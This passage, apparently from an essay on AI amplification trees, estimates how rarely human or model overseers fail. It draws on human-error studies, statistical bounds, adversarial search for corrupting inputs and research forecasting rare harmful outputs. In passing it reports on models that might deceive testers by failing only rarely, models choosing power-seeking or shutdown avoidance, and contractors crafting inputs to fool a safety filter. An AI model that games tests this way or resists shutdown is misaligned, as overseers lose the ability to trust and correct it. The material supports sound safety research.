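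A broad correlation suggests that these methods can distinguish error-prone tasks from safer ones. It is weaker evidence for the exact figures, especially the small ones. If each crew has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing a task, the chance that at least one of 14 crews fails is about 1.4%. Simulators can therefore be used to check a predicted failure rate of 10% much more easily than one of 0.1%.

### Errors in written reasoning

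An overseer reads and writes rather than turning valves, so programming and spreadsheet work are closer comparisons. Each line of code or spreadsheet cell is a small piece of reasoning, and inspectors can often establish whether it is right. Panko's two reviews include these figures:

| Work | Sample | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code inspected in industry | More than 6,000 inspections | 1.9% of lines |
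| Code at Cisco Systems | 2,500 inspections | 3.2% of lines |
| Code at AT&T | 2.5 million lines | 3.7% of lines |
| Spreadsheets built in laboratories | 967 people in 14 studies | 3.9% of cells |
| Spreadsheets in real use, close inspection | 3 spreadsheets | 1.2% to 2.5% of cells |
| Spreadsheets in real use, tax audit | 7 spreadsheets | 0.4% of cells |

The last figure is probably too low, because the auditors' technique was unlikely to catch most errors. The laboratory figure might not apply to careful professionals. Powell warns in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* against uncritically using laboratory error rates to infer rates in working spreadsheets, since the conditions differ. Still, estimates from the two kinds of evidence differ by only a factor of a few, which is close by the standards of this field.

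Small error rates add up in spreadsheets much as the argument from scale predicts. If each cell has a 3.9% chance of error and errors are independent, a sheet of 25 cells has a 63% chance of containing at least one. In the experiments that Panko reviewed in 2000, most sheets had 25 to 50 cells and 51% contained errors. Panko later compiled intensive inspections of 85 spreadsheets in real use, which found errors in 94% of them.

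Panko and Sprague gave the same simple task to 102 undergraduates and to 17 business students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet experience. The undergraduates got 2.2% of cells wrong and the experienced students 1.1%, but with so few experienced participants, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Working in groups had a larger effect. In one experiment, 35 people working alone got 4.6% of cells wrong, while 15 groups of three got 1.0% wrong. If each group had voted on every cell and recognised every correct answer, the formula for three independent overseers would predict about 0.6%. In another experiment, the error rate was 5.6% for people working alone, 3.8% for pairs and 1.9% for groups of four. These results somewhat support redundancy, though the groups discussed rather than voted, and their members were different people.

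### Finding a mistake afterwards

People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total, inspectors found an average of 60% of the errors in a spreadsheet. One person inspecting software typically finds only 20% to 40% of the errors, which is why companies use teams.

Some errors are harder to find than others. In an experiment with experienced spreadsheet developers, fewer than 10% of participants caught each of the three hardest errors out of 14, and nobody found them all. An error that each inspector has a 10% chance of catching has a 28% chance of surviving 12 inspections. If every inspection instead caught 60% of the remaining errors, whatever they were, 12 inspections would reduce an error rate of 3.9% to less than one in a million.

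When overseers check one another's work, omissions are particularly hard to detect because they leave no visible error on the page. An overseer reviewing a comparison of two transit systems might correct an arithmetic error in the fares but not notice that nobody had asked about disabled passengers.

People also misjudge their own reliability. Panko and Featherman asked participants to estimate the chance that they had made an error in the spreadsheet they had just built. The median answer was 10%, but 86% of participants had made one. Afterwards, the researchers asked a class to raise their hands if they thought they were in the 14% without errors, and well over half did. An overseer's estimate of how rarely they fail is therefore poor evidence about p, even for ordinary mistakes they could check.

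### The example tree at measured rates

If each of the 1.11 billion consultations in the example tree amounted to a single action of the kind in these studies, the expected number of failures would be:

| Error rate | Basis for the figure | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Upper end of Panko's range for writing, calculating and programming | 56 million |
| 1% | Lower end of the same range | 11 million |
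| 0.5% | Simple tasks such as flipping switches | 5.6 million |
| 0.1% | Code that has passed several stages of testing | 1.1 million |
| 0.001% | Suggested minimum for combined failures at a nuclear plant | 11,000 |

A careful person plausibly gets a single action wrong 0.1% to 5% of the time, with the lower end requiring a lot of checking. A fifteen-minute consultation could easily include more than one action. If an overseer has to get ten things right, with a 2% chance of error on each, the consultation fails about 18% of the time, which would mean about 200 million failures in the tree.

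A tree this large will contain enormous numbers of ordinary mistakes, so a project that needed every consultation to go right would fail. Amplification can work only if most wrong answers do no harm further up the tree or if the overseers correct them.

Human error rates may be close to the limit of what voting can correct. When ten decisions feed into each result and a vote among three works perfectly, the failure rate keeps falling from round to round only if it starts below about 3%. Panko reports rates both above and below that threshold for code and spreadsheets. A project could get below it by having overseers check their work before voting, though this would take more time.

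### Mistakes by people who are trying to help

These error rates combine lapses with failures that would recur. In one of Panko's experiments, 23% of the errors were mechanical, such as typing mistakes or pointing to the wrong cell. Another 45% were errors of logic, and 31% were omissions. The mechanical errors were probably lapses, but many of the errors of logic would recur. The total error rate is therefore an upper limit on the rate of lapses in those tasks, which could be several times lower.

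These experiments are much less informative about bad inputs than about ordinary mistakes. The participants built spreadsheets and the crews handled simulated accidents, but nobody was trying to change what they cared about. An overseer's 2% error rate on ordinary spreadsheet cells doesn't show how they would respond to a proof that someone will torture them, or to a persuasive case for sabotaging the project.

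Human reliability analysis also tends to assume good intentions. Kelly and Boring summarise one modern view of human error as "Nobody comes to work to do a bad job!" This is a sensible starting point for improving a control room, where blaming the operator often hides a confusing display or a poor procedure. In an amplification tree, we also need to measure whether the overseer still wants to do a good job.

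HEART includes one condition that concerns motives, a conflict between short-term and long-term objectives. It covers cases milder than a change of allegiance, such as an employee who makes a quick fix and puts off the main problem. Bell and Williams report that nobody has studied this condition systematically.

The published error rates would look the same whether a small number of the errors were deliberate or none were. If one in every 10,000 recorded errors had been deliberate, researchers counting wrong cells would almost certainly not have noticed. With an overall error rate of 1%, deliberate errors would then occur in one consultation in a million, and the example tree would contain about 1,111 of them.

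## Estimating failure rates too small to observe

A change of motive would have to be far rarer than an ordinary mistake for a billion consultations to go by without one. Experimenters cannot measure a rate that low by counting failures, because they would probably never see any. They can still learn something from a long run without failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose testers put n questions to an overseer, drawn independently from the questions the tree would ask, and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%:

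(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If p were higher than 3/n, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that p is below 3/n also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

To support a claim that p is below one in a billion, testers would need three billion clean trials, nearly three times the number of consultations in the example tree. At fifteen minutes each, these trials would fill more than 9,000 forty-year careers. Keeping the chance of any failure in the tree to 1% requires a far lower p, and establishing it would take about 300 times as many clean trials as the tree has consultations. That ratio is the same for a tree of any size, so this kind of testing always takes more work than running the tree once.

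The rule also counts only the failures that testers recognise. If they notice a fraction c of them, the bound becomes 3/(cn). If they catch 60% of errors, as inspectors did in Panko's spreadsheet experiments, the bound is 5/n. An overseer who has turned against the task may hide it well. If testers would notice 1% of such cases, the bound is 300/n.

### Christiano's search for attacks

Christiano has suggested looking for bad inputs by brute force. He thinks that testing 10⁸ random questions would be easy, because one run of the process can generate many questions and testers need to try only the suspicious ones on an overseer. Writing that many by hand would take ten people about 50 years, since one person who writes a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year. Christiano would be surprised if the search found an attack on a careful overseer. If it did, he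 suspects that the designers could strengthen the overseer against it.

Testing only the suspicious questions saves a lot of work, but it assumes that testers can recognize them. A question that looked like an ordinary query about bus fares would never reach an overseer, even if it led to something dangerous.

If all 10⁸ questions are harmless, the rule of three gives an upper bound on p of 3 in 10⁸. That allows about 33 failures in the example tree, or about 3,300 if testers would recognise only 1% of them.

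A random sample of 10⁸ would also miss about 37% of the questions with a probability µ of 10⁻⁸. If there were 10⁸ equally likely questions, testers would need about 2.1 billion random draws to be 95% sure of seeing every one, but only 10⁸ checks if they worked through a list. Designers who restrict overseers to a fixed set of inputs can therefore check every input instead of sampling. One pass would expose every input on which the overseer always fails, as long as testers recognise the failures. It would miss most lapses, but voting can deal with those.

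### Searching where attacks are likely

Christiano suspects that even a little effort to aim the search would turn up attacks at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. If aiming multiplies the rate by k, a clean search shows that kp is below 3/n, so p is below 3/(kn). For 10⁸ clean questions, this gives:

| Speed-up k | Upper bound on p | Expected failures still allowed in the example tree |
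|---|---|---|
| 1 (random) | 3 in 100 million | 33 |
| 10 | 3 in a billion | 3.3 |
| 100 | 3 in 10 billion | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 100 billion | 0.033 |

With a speed-up of 1,000, the chance of any failure in the tree would be at most about 3%. But k is a guess, and nobody can measure it without first finding attacks both ways. It is also an average over different kinds of attack. If the searchers never think of a threat backed by a mathematical proof, k is zero for that kind of threat, and finding no attacks is no evidence against it.

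In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Filan interviews Ziegler, whose team at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, ran into this problem in 2022. The team trained a filter to block any sentence in a story that introduced an injury, and paid contractors to write sentences that would fool it. Ziegler thought the contractors had used only a handful of strategies and had almost certainly missed others. Training on their examples made the filter somewhat harder to fool in the same ways, but did not measurably improve its performance on ordinary text.

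Testers can limit the effect of an incomplete search by choosing some of the questions at random. If half of the 10⁸ questions are random draws and no failures occur, the upper bound on p is 6 in 10⁸, whatever the searchers overlooked in the other half.

### The same problem in flight software

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a program with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be about 114 years.

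Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. If a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. A trained imitation of an overseer has some of this advantage, since it can answer test questions day and night on many machines. But they point out that testers must also decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. For an amplification tree, someone or something would have to judge three billion answers.

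Calculating a group's reliability from tests of its members does not solve the problem, because the members may share a weakness. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. If a shared weakness makes two fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would believe the system hundreds of times safer than it is. Designers who test single overseers and then calculate the failure rate of a voting group run the same risk.

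Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how confident a clean test should make someone. For an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate, they derived the probability that a system will survive for a further time t after surviving for t₀:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another thousand. By the same formula, an overseer who has answered 100 million questions without failing has about an 8% chance of getting through the whole example tree. A 99% chance would require about 110 billion answers without a failure.

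An observer with good reason to trust the system in advance can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from the earlier trust. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that engineers could justify enough trust in advance. If a development method has succeeded in all of n projects, an observer who began in ignorance should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes. A proof may contain mistakes, and the formal description of the system and its surroundings that it relies on may be wrong. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not dramatically.

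The research field in Kosoy's comparison gives human overseers a track record of a sort, since it does about as much thinking as the example tree. If nobody in the field ever turned against the work, the rule of three would bound p at 2.7 in a billion, ten times lower than the bound from Christiano's random search. However, this record pools thousands of people, most of whom faced familiar questions, and nobody checked every quarter-hour of their work for quiet sabotage.

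Repairing each weakness as it appears brings diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose average time between failures rose from about 290 to about 1,050 as engineers fixed it. The total testing time needed to reach each average rose from 22 times the first to 70 times the second. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so only another long clean run would show that it had worked. The same goes for strengthening an overseer. A warning about one kind of manipulation might make the person more suspicious of honest colleagues, and the earlier clean results would no longer fully apply.

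Later work on software has not solved this problem. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing can bound the rate of unsafe failures, but says that in practice the bound is too loose for systems such as avionics. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is somewhat more hopeful, arguing that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

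### A component that might be perfect

Engineers can sometimes argue that a component has no dangerous faults, which is a different claim from saying that it fails very rarely. Littlewood and Rushby (2011) developed this idea in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, drawing on the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. The plant has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no faults.

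A shutdown fails only if both systems fail. Ordinarily, engineers cannot multiply the two failure rates, because a situation that is hard for one system is likely to be hard for the other. But whether the backup is perfect does not depend on the situation, so this multiplication is legitimate:

P(shutdown fails) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

Here p_A is the chance that the main system fails when needed, p_B is the chance that the backup has any dangerous fault, and C is the chance of a flaw common to both, such as a mistaken safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻³, 10⁻² and 10⁻⁵ as plausible values for p_A, p_B and C, which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵. They think testing can support a p_A as low as about 10⁻⁴. UK nuclear guidance recommends against claiming a common-cause probability below 10⁻⁵, so even this argument can't support a failure probability close to one in a billion.

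In an amplification tree, the simple component could be a filter that lets overseers see only inputs from an approved list. If the filter and the list are both perfect, no overseer sees a bad input. The chance that any overseer in the tree ever sees one is therefore at most p_B, however many consultations the tree contains, so p_B matters more for a tree than the product does.

Testing alone can't establish that a tree contains no bad inputs. Suppose the designers initially think there is a 90% chance that it contains none, and a 10% chance that one consultation in a billion contains one. After 10⁸ consultations without a bad input, the 10% falls only to 9.1%, because that result was likely in either case. If the suspected rate were instead one in ten million, the same test would cut its probability from 10% to about one in 200,000. Tests can rule out the higher failure rates, but the designers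 need some other argument to rule out the very low ones.

For a small program, that argument might be a proof. Programmers could plausibly prove that a filter passes only what is on its list, but not that everything on the list is harmless to a person, because nobody has a formal description of what would corrupt a person. The people who approve the list might overlook the same argument that would mislead the overseer, and 10⁻⁵ seems far too low an estimate of the probability of this shared flaw.

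### Forecasting from near misses

An overseer in a real system would be a trained model, so testers can test it in ways they can't test a person. They can ask it the same question 10,000 times with no memory carried over between attempts, read the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and alter its internal workings. This lets them measure how close it comes to failing, even on questions it usually answers well.

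Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such near misses to predict failures in much larger samples. For each question, they measured θ(x), the chance that the model's answer would show a given unwanted behaviour. They took the ten questions with the highest values and converted each value into a score, −log(−log θ). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of record events such as floods, suggests that the highest scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. Extending the line gives a forecast for samples that nobody has tested.

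In effect, each time the number of questions grows tenfold, −log θ for the worst question shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the worst question in 100 makes a model fail once in a million attempts, and the worst in 1,000 makes it fail once in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ θ has dropped by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps dropping by a third, the worst question in a million makes the model fail 6.5% of the time, and the worst in a billion 45% of the time. A large tree can therefore contain questions that are close to bad inputs, even if the model lapsed only occasionally in a small test.

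The forecast is also sensitive to the failure rate of a single question. If the worst question in 1,000 had caused a failure once in 100,000 attempts instead of once in 10,000, the forecast for a billion questions would be 2% rather than 45%. Jones and colleagues use ten points instead of two, but they also warn that the results are sensitive to which questions are in the test.

The tests used requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, and multiple-choice questions in which a model could choose to seek power or avoid being shut down. When 900 questions were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous substances were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions. This is good evidence that near misses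 are informative.

The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many questions as the test sample. The example tree is a million times larger than a sample of 1,000 questions. Testers could reduce that ratio to a thousand by starting with about a million questions, although nobody has checked the method with a sample that large. The method also assumes that the tested questions come from the same distribution as the later ones.

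Some failures give no warning. If an overseer fails only on the exact phrase "not playing solitaire", similar phrases may produce no near misses. In Filan's interview, Ziegler describes a more worrying possibility, in which a deceptive model fails at random, rarely enough to get through training but often enough to fail at some point in use.

### Making rare failures common

Measuring θ(x) by repetition is expensive when it is small. Importance sampling reduces the cost by making failures more common by a known amount and then correcting for it. Testers draw answers from an altered model that fails more often, and estimate θ(x) as the average of

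[P(y) / Q(y)] × h(y)

where P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities that the original and the altered model give the answer y, and h(y) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. If the altered model is 10,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. This is a rigorous version of Christiano's aimed search, with a calculated weight in place of the guessed speed-up.

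In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made the altered models by "steering", adding a pattern associated with unsafe answers to a model's internal activity. They could estimate a failure chance of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. They could also blend the original model back in, so that the altered model could still produce any answer the original could. Random questions serve the same purpose in Christiano's search.

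Angell and colleagues ran the method on five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it produced only its single most likely answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For one request, the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. Approving a question in one wording is therefore little evidence that another wording is safe. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against only 10,000 repetitions per question, so the figures far below one in 10,000 are less certain.

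Other researchers have estimated p itself, the failure rate across a whole distribution of questions. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often random inputs make small models produce a particular word fragment. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times to establish the true rates, and chose fragments with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then tested how well each method could estimate those rates from 65,536 runs.

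Importance sampling did best, but it has to find inputs that trigger the failure. Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need such inputs. It records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and pairs every first part with every second part. From 65,536 records, this makes about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may correspond to a failure that no tested input produced. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

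Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found problems with both approaches. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero, which could be mistaken for perfect safety. Recombination tends to overestimate. Their method divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones, just as a one in a billion event can be divided into nine successive steps that each have a one in ten chance. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat recombination on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other. When underestimates counted as much worse, recombination could do better. Safety testers would probably prefer recombination because it errs towards caution.

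These estimates reach the rates that matter for a large tree, but they were made under very favourable conditions. The models had at most four layers, the researchers could specify the input distribution exactly, and a computer could recognise the target output without any judgement.

### Imitations and the people they imitate

Testers could apply all of these methods to a trained imitation of a person if they had access to its internal workings. They could collect realistic questions by starting at the root of a tree and following randomly chosen subquestions downwards. Recognising failure would be harder. Angell and colleagues used other models as judges and acknowledge that a capable misaligned system might behave harmfully in ways a judge would miss. For example, a judge could easily mistake an overseer's deliberate omission of one important consideration for forgetfulness.

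Few of the methods work on humans. Testers cannot raise a volunteer's chance of sabotage by a known factor, or erase the volunteer's memory and ask the same question 10,000 times. They might ask people to rate how close each message came to persuading them and extrapolate from the highest ratings, but they would first need evidence that such ratings predict whether people actually change their minds.

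The imitation's failure rate can also differ from the person's. A model trained on 100,000 of someone's answers has probably seen no example of what that person does once in a billion times, so its behaviour in those cases depends on how its training generalises. The imitation's rate is the relevant one for a working system, but HCH assumes perfect copies, so its reliability depends on the person's own rate. Direct testing is unlikely to push the bound on that rate far below the 3 in 10⁸ that Christiano's random search could reach.

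## Whether questions grow stranger deeper in the tree

A bound on the failure rate holds only for questions like those the testers asked. The more a tree's questions differ from the test questions, the less testers can conclude about the tree from clean results.

### Carrying a measured rate down the tree

Let q_test(x) be the chance that a test question is x, and q_d(x) the chance that a question at depth d is x. Suppose that no question is more than r times as common at depth d as in the test, so that q_d(x) ≤ r × q_test(x) for every x. Multiplying both sides by θ(x), the overseer's chance of failing on x, and adding up over all questions gives

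p_d = Σ q_d(x) θ(x) ≤ r × Σ q_test(x) θ(x) = r × p_test

The failure rate at depth d is therefore at most r times the rate in the test. It reaches that limit only if every question the overseer might fail on becomes r times as common. If easy questions become more common instead, the failure rate falls.

A modest drift at each level can compound into a large one by the leaves. If each level can at most double how common any question is, r is 2 after one level and 2⁹ = 512 after nine. An overseer who failed on one test question in a billion could fail on one leaf question in two million, and the example tree could have about 539 expected failures instead of 1.1. If each level could make a question at most 20% more common, r would be only about 5 at the leaves.

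The bound does not hold for questions that had no chance of appearing in the test, because multiplying a test probability of zero by r still gives zero. If such questions make up a share u of those at depth d, the best bound is that p_d is at most r × p_test + u. If u is one in a million, a billion leaves could contain 1,000 failures, however well the overseer did in the test.

Testers could avoid much of this difficulty by taking their questions from trees. If they draw a tenth of the questions from each of the example tree's ten levels, any question is at least a tenth as common in the test as it is at any one depth. So r is at most 10 at every depth, no matter how strange the questions become. The test trees would need the same kind of root questions and the same overseers as the real ones. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that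 learns to delegate work to copies of itself, and the mix of subtasks at each depth depends on the model's current parameters. Each round of training can therefore change the questions everywhere below the root, and earlier tests may no longer apply.

### Why a subquestion might be simpler than its parent

Christiano argues that questions should become more ordinary with depth. He measures a question's complexity as k(Q) = −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the chance that he picks Q at random. He imagines that half of the time he would pick some other question first and then choose one of the subquestions that come up in answering it.

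The derivation has three steps:

1. Let Q′ be a subquestion, let Q₁, Q₂ and so on be all the questions that would give rise to it, and let each of these have N subquestions. Picking one of the parents and then choosing Q′ is one way to arrive at Q′, so µ(Q′) is at least Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N.
2. Suppose the actual parent, Q, accounts for no more than 1/(2N) of the sum Σ µ(Qᵢ). The sum is then at least 2N × µ(Q).
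3. It follows that µ(Q′) is at least µ(Q), so the subquestion is no more complex than its parent. If Q accounts for less than 1/(2N), the subquestion is strictly simpler.

With 16 subquestions per question, 2N is 32, or 2⁵. Someone who sees only a subquestion must have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing its parent question, so each subquestion has to discard about five bits of information about its parent. In the example tree, with ten subquestions per question, each has to discard about 4.3 bits.

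Christiano's example is "When did [a] happen?", where [a] points to some event. The question might come up in deciding whether [a] helped to cause the Great Depression, or whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Suppose there are 40 possible parent questions, each with a 1 in 100 million chance of being picked. With N at 16, the subquestion's chance of being picked is at least 1.25 in 100 million, which is slightly higher than each parent's, so the subquestion is slightly simpler. With only eight such parents, its chance is at least 0.25 in 100 million, so it might be four times as rare as each parent.

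Each step has a weak point. In the first, a question can count as simple just because overseers often ask it. If an overseer routinely responded to political questions by asking for the most persuasive extremist argument, that request would be simple by this definition but still dangerous. The derivation shows that subquestions are common, but a separate argument is needed to show that common questions are safe.

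The second step fails for subquestions that contain details of their parents. For example, "How many people would use a tunnel from the harbour to the airport in its first year?" reveals a lot about its parent question. In the worst case, every question below the root has only one possible parent, and the guarantee weakens by a factor of 32 at each level. After nine levels, a question could be 35 trillion times as rare as the root. Starting from a complexity of 8, it could reach 21.5, well inside the range where Christiano did not know whether attacks would appear.

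The third step allows a question to be as complex as its parent, but the plan needs complexity to keep falling until the questions are too simple to split. A small circle of strange questions that lead only to one another might never become that simple. Christiano, who was sure that his definition was wrong, suspected that a better account would require the network of questions and subquestions to be a "small set expander", which roughly means that any small group of questions links to many questions outside it. Nobody has shown that the questions people ask form such a network.

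Christiano also mentions two reasons for optimism. The root question usually comes from a wide range of possible questions, which effectively adds parents. And if a subquestion is of a much simpler kind, he may think of it directly, without going through a parent.

### Searches and missing context

The derivation concerns questions that arise from a person's reasoning. Udell worries about overseers who run an automated search and read whatever it returns. He takes the rarity of corrupting texts as evidence about human thought but not about computer searches, which can carry out computations no brain could. He compares this to the difference between picking library books at random and reading books an adversary has recommended.

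The ratio r gives some idea of how much a search could matter. If a search draws M candidate texts at random and returns the one with the highest score, it is at most M times as likely to return any particular text as a single draw would be. A search through a million candidates can therefore raise r by a factor of a million in one step, about 2,000 times as much as nine levels of doubling. If one candidate in a trillion would corrupt the overseer, a search through a trillion candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one that would. If the search scores texts by how persuasive they are, it might well return the corrupting text.

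This limit applies only if the candidates resemble the test questions. If a program assembles candidates in ways that no tester tried, such as by combining random characters, r has no limit. Udell's rulebook would forbid open-ended searches for this reason. That would rule out some of the most useful things an AI system can do, such as searching for proofs, designs and software bugs. But designers could also keep M small or let overseers see only a yes-or-no result.

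Even a question that a person wrote can be strange in isolation. People judge a request partly by its source, its tone and what came before it. An overseer who sees only "Is [7] larger than [8]?" has none of these cues, even though the wording is ordinary. In θ(x), x stands for everything the overseer sees, so a sentence inside a report and the same sentence alone are different inputs. A failure rate measured on one may not apply to the other.

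### Experiments in splitting work between people

The research organisation Ought tried some of this with human participants. Its progress update (Ought, 2018) describes Mosaic, a web app in which people split questions recursively, and Relay, which let them divide the work in other ways. *Solving math problems by relay*, a participant's account of a relay experiment, describes a problem about prime numbers. One intermediate step was to write a fast primality test, which took about ten minutes and required no understanding of the full problem. Christiano's derivation needs subquestions like this one, which could arise from many different problems.

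Ought later moved from splitting tasks to splitting the evaluation of experts' work. In one experiment (Ought, 2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that counted against it. Judges who had not read the review then assessed one step each, without seeing the others. The argument passed only if every step passed.

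The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the main claim were 55% accurate, which is about chance. Accuracy was 65% when the only evidence was quotations, and 69% when there were also subclaims. Ought chose the scoring settings after seeing the results, and the difference between 65% and 69% may be due to chance.

Some of the mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", but meant these as insults to immature adults. Hints elsewhere in the review made this clear, but they were too scattered to fit into a 200-character quotation. Under one scoring rule, nine false claims passed, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing.

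These quotations were all in ordinary English, and a test on ordinary English would not have predicted the errors. But the arguments had at most two levels below the main claim, and experts wrote them in advance. The experiment therefore can't show how questions change over nine levels when each overseer writes the next question.

### Messages passed from person to person

Psychologists have studied longer sequences with transmission chains, where each participant reads the previous one's message and writes one for the next. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) ran 14 chains of eight positions with 154 people. The first person in each chain read balanced articles about either nuclear energy or food additives. Each chain split into two branches at the sixth position, and in one branch the sixth person also read the original articles.

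Messages about nuclear energy, the more frightening topic, became more negative along the chains. For food additives, the change was not statistically significant. Overall, 74% of the statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% for food additives. Showing people the original articles again made their messages more accurate (20% of statements were distorted, compared with 61% otherwise) but not significantly less negative.

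If half the statements in the articles were negative, negative statements about nuclear energy became about one and a half times as common on average. That is a small value of r for one broad kind of statement, though particular alarming claims may have spread much more. The original articles did not restore the balance, which is more worrying for amplification because it suggests that giving deep overseers the root question again might not undo a change in tone. But participants could write whatever they liked, whereas an overseer has a specific question to answer. Participants who knew more about the topic also tended to write less negative messages, which is encouraging if the designers choose a well-informed overseer.

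Iterated-learning experiments study a similar process. Each participant learns something from examples, such as the words of an artificial language, and then produces the examples for the next participant. Jagiello and Hills cite work by Simon Kirby and colleagues to support the idea that messages change in ways that make them easier to learn. In the Bayesian theory of these experiments, what passes along the chain moves towards what the learners expected before they saw any examples.

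This theory predicts that questions deep in an amplification tree will come to resemble whatever the overseer finds most natural to ask. They would be less strange to the overseer than the root question was, but they could still be bad questions if the overseer's natural way of seeing a problem is wrong.

### Messages passed between models

Language models make much longer chains possible. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tested six models on three tasks: rephrasing a text, taking inspiration from it and continuing it. They started from 20 texts written by people and ran each combination of model, task and text five times, for a total of 1,800 chains of 50 steps each. At every step, they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

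To measure how strongly a chain pulled texts together, they fitted a straight line:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s is 0.2, two texts that start ten points apart end two points apart. The strength of the pull is 1 − s, and repeated chains would settle at I / (1 − s). Every combination of model, task and property had a settling point. The pull was strongest for continuing a text and weakest for rephrasing it, so overseers given narrow instructions should drift less than those allowed to write freely.

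Results after one step often failed to predict later results. On one task, Mistral-7B wrote less toxic text than Llama3-8B at the first step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic. Testers who looked only at the first level of a tree could therefore choose the wrong model. But the settling points that Perez and colleagues estimated from the first ten steps matched the results after 50 steps fairly well, so it may be possible to extrapolate from shallow trees to deep ones.

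In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran chains of 100 steps, 100 times each. At each step, a copy of Gemini 3.0 Flash had to pass on the important parts of a text to the next copy. On average, 8.8 of the 26 facts in a short news article survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. Hedges disappeared fastest, with half gone after a single step.

Another test started from ten texts on artificial sweeteners that ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the gap between the highest and lowest average scores shrank from 4.81 to 0.60. The cautious texts became more assertive and the extreme ones less so. Messages became blander as they got further from the original, which is roughly the opposite of growing stranger.

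Bland messages don't guarantee a small r. Suppose half of the questions at some depth turn into one default question that made up one in 1,000 test questions. Then r is at least 500, even if the overseer never fails on that question. The bound is very pessimistic in this case, and would be realistic only if the overseer got the default question wrong.

Losing hedges is more serious, because it can leave the overseer with a false premise. *EAIR* (2026), a study of AI agents that hand work to one another in business settings, reports that 137 of 146 first summaries dropped the uncertainty a manager had expressed. The scope of the task drifted in at most 3.3% of cases at any hand-off, so a reviewer who checked only whether the agents were still doing the right task would have found almost no problems.

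Designers have some control over these changes. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), adding steps to a chain of translations usually added distortion. Tighter instructions reduced the distortion, as did a lower temperature, which makes a model's output less random. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), researchers showed an agent a slanted set of social media comments and measured how far its conclusions shifted those of later agents. Withholding the comments from the later agents cut the shift by 54% over two hand-offs. The agents almost never repeated the comments' claims, so someone reading their messages would have had trouble finding the cause of the shift.

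### Subtasks that agents invent

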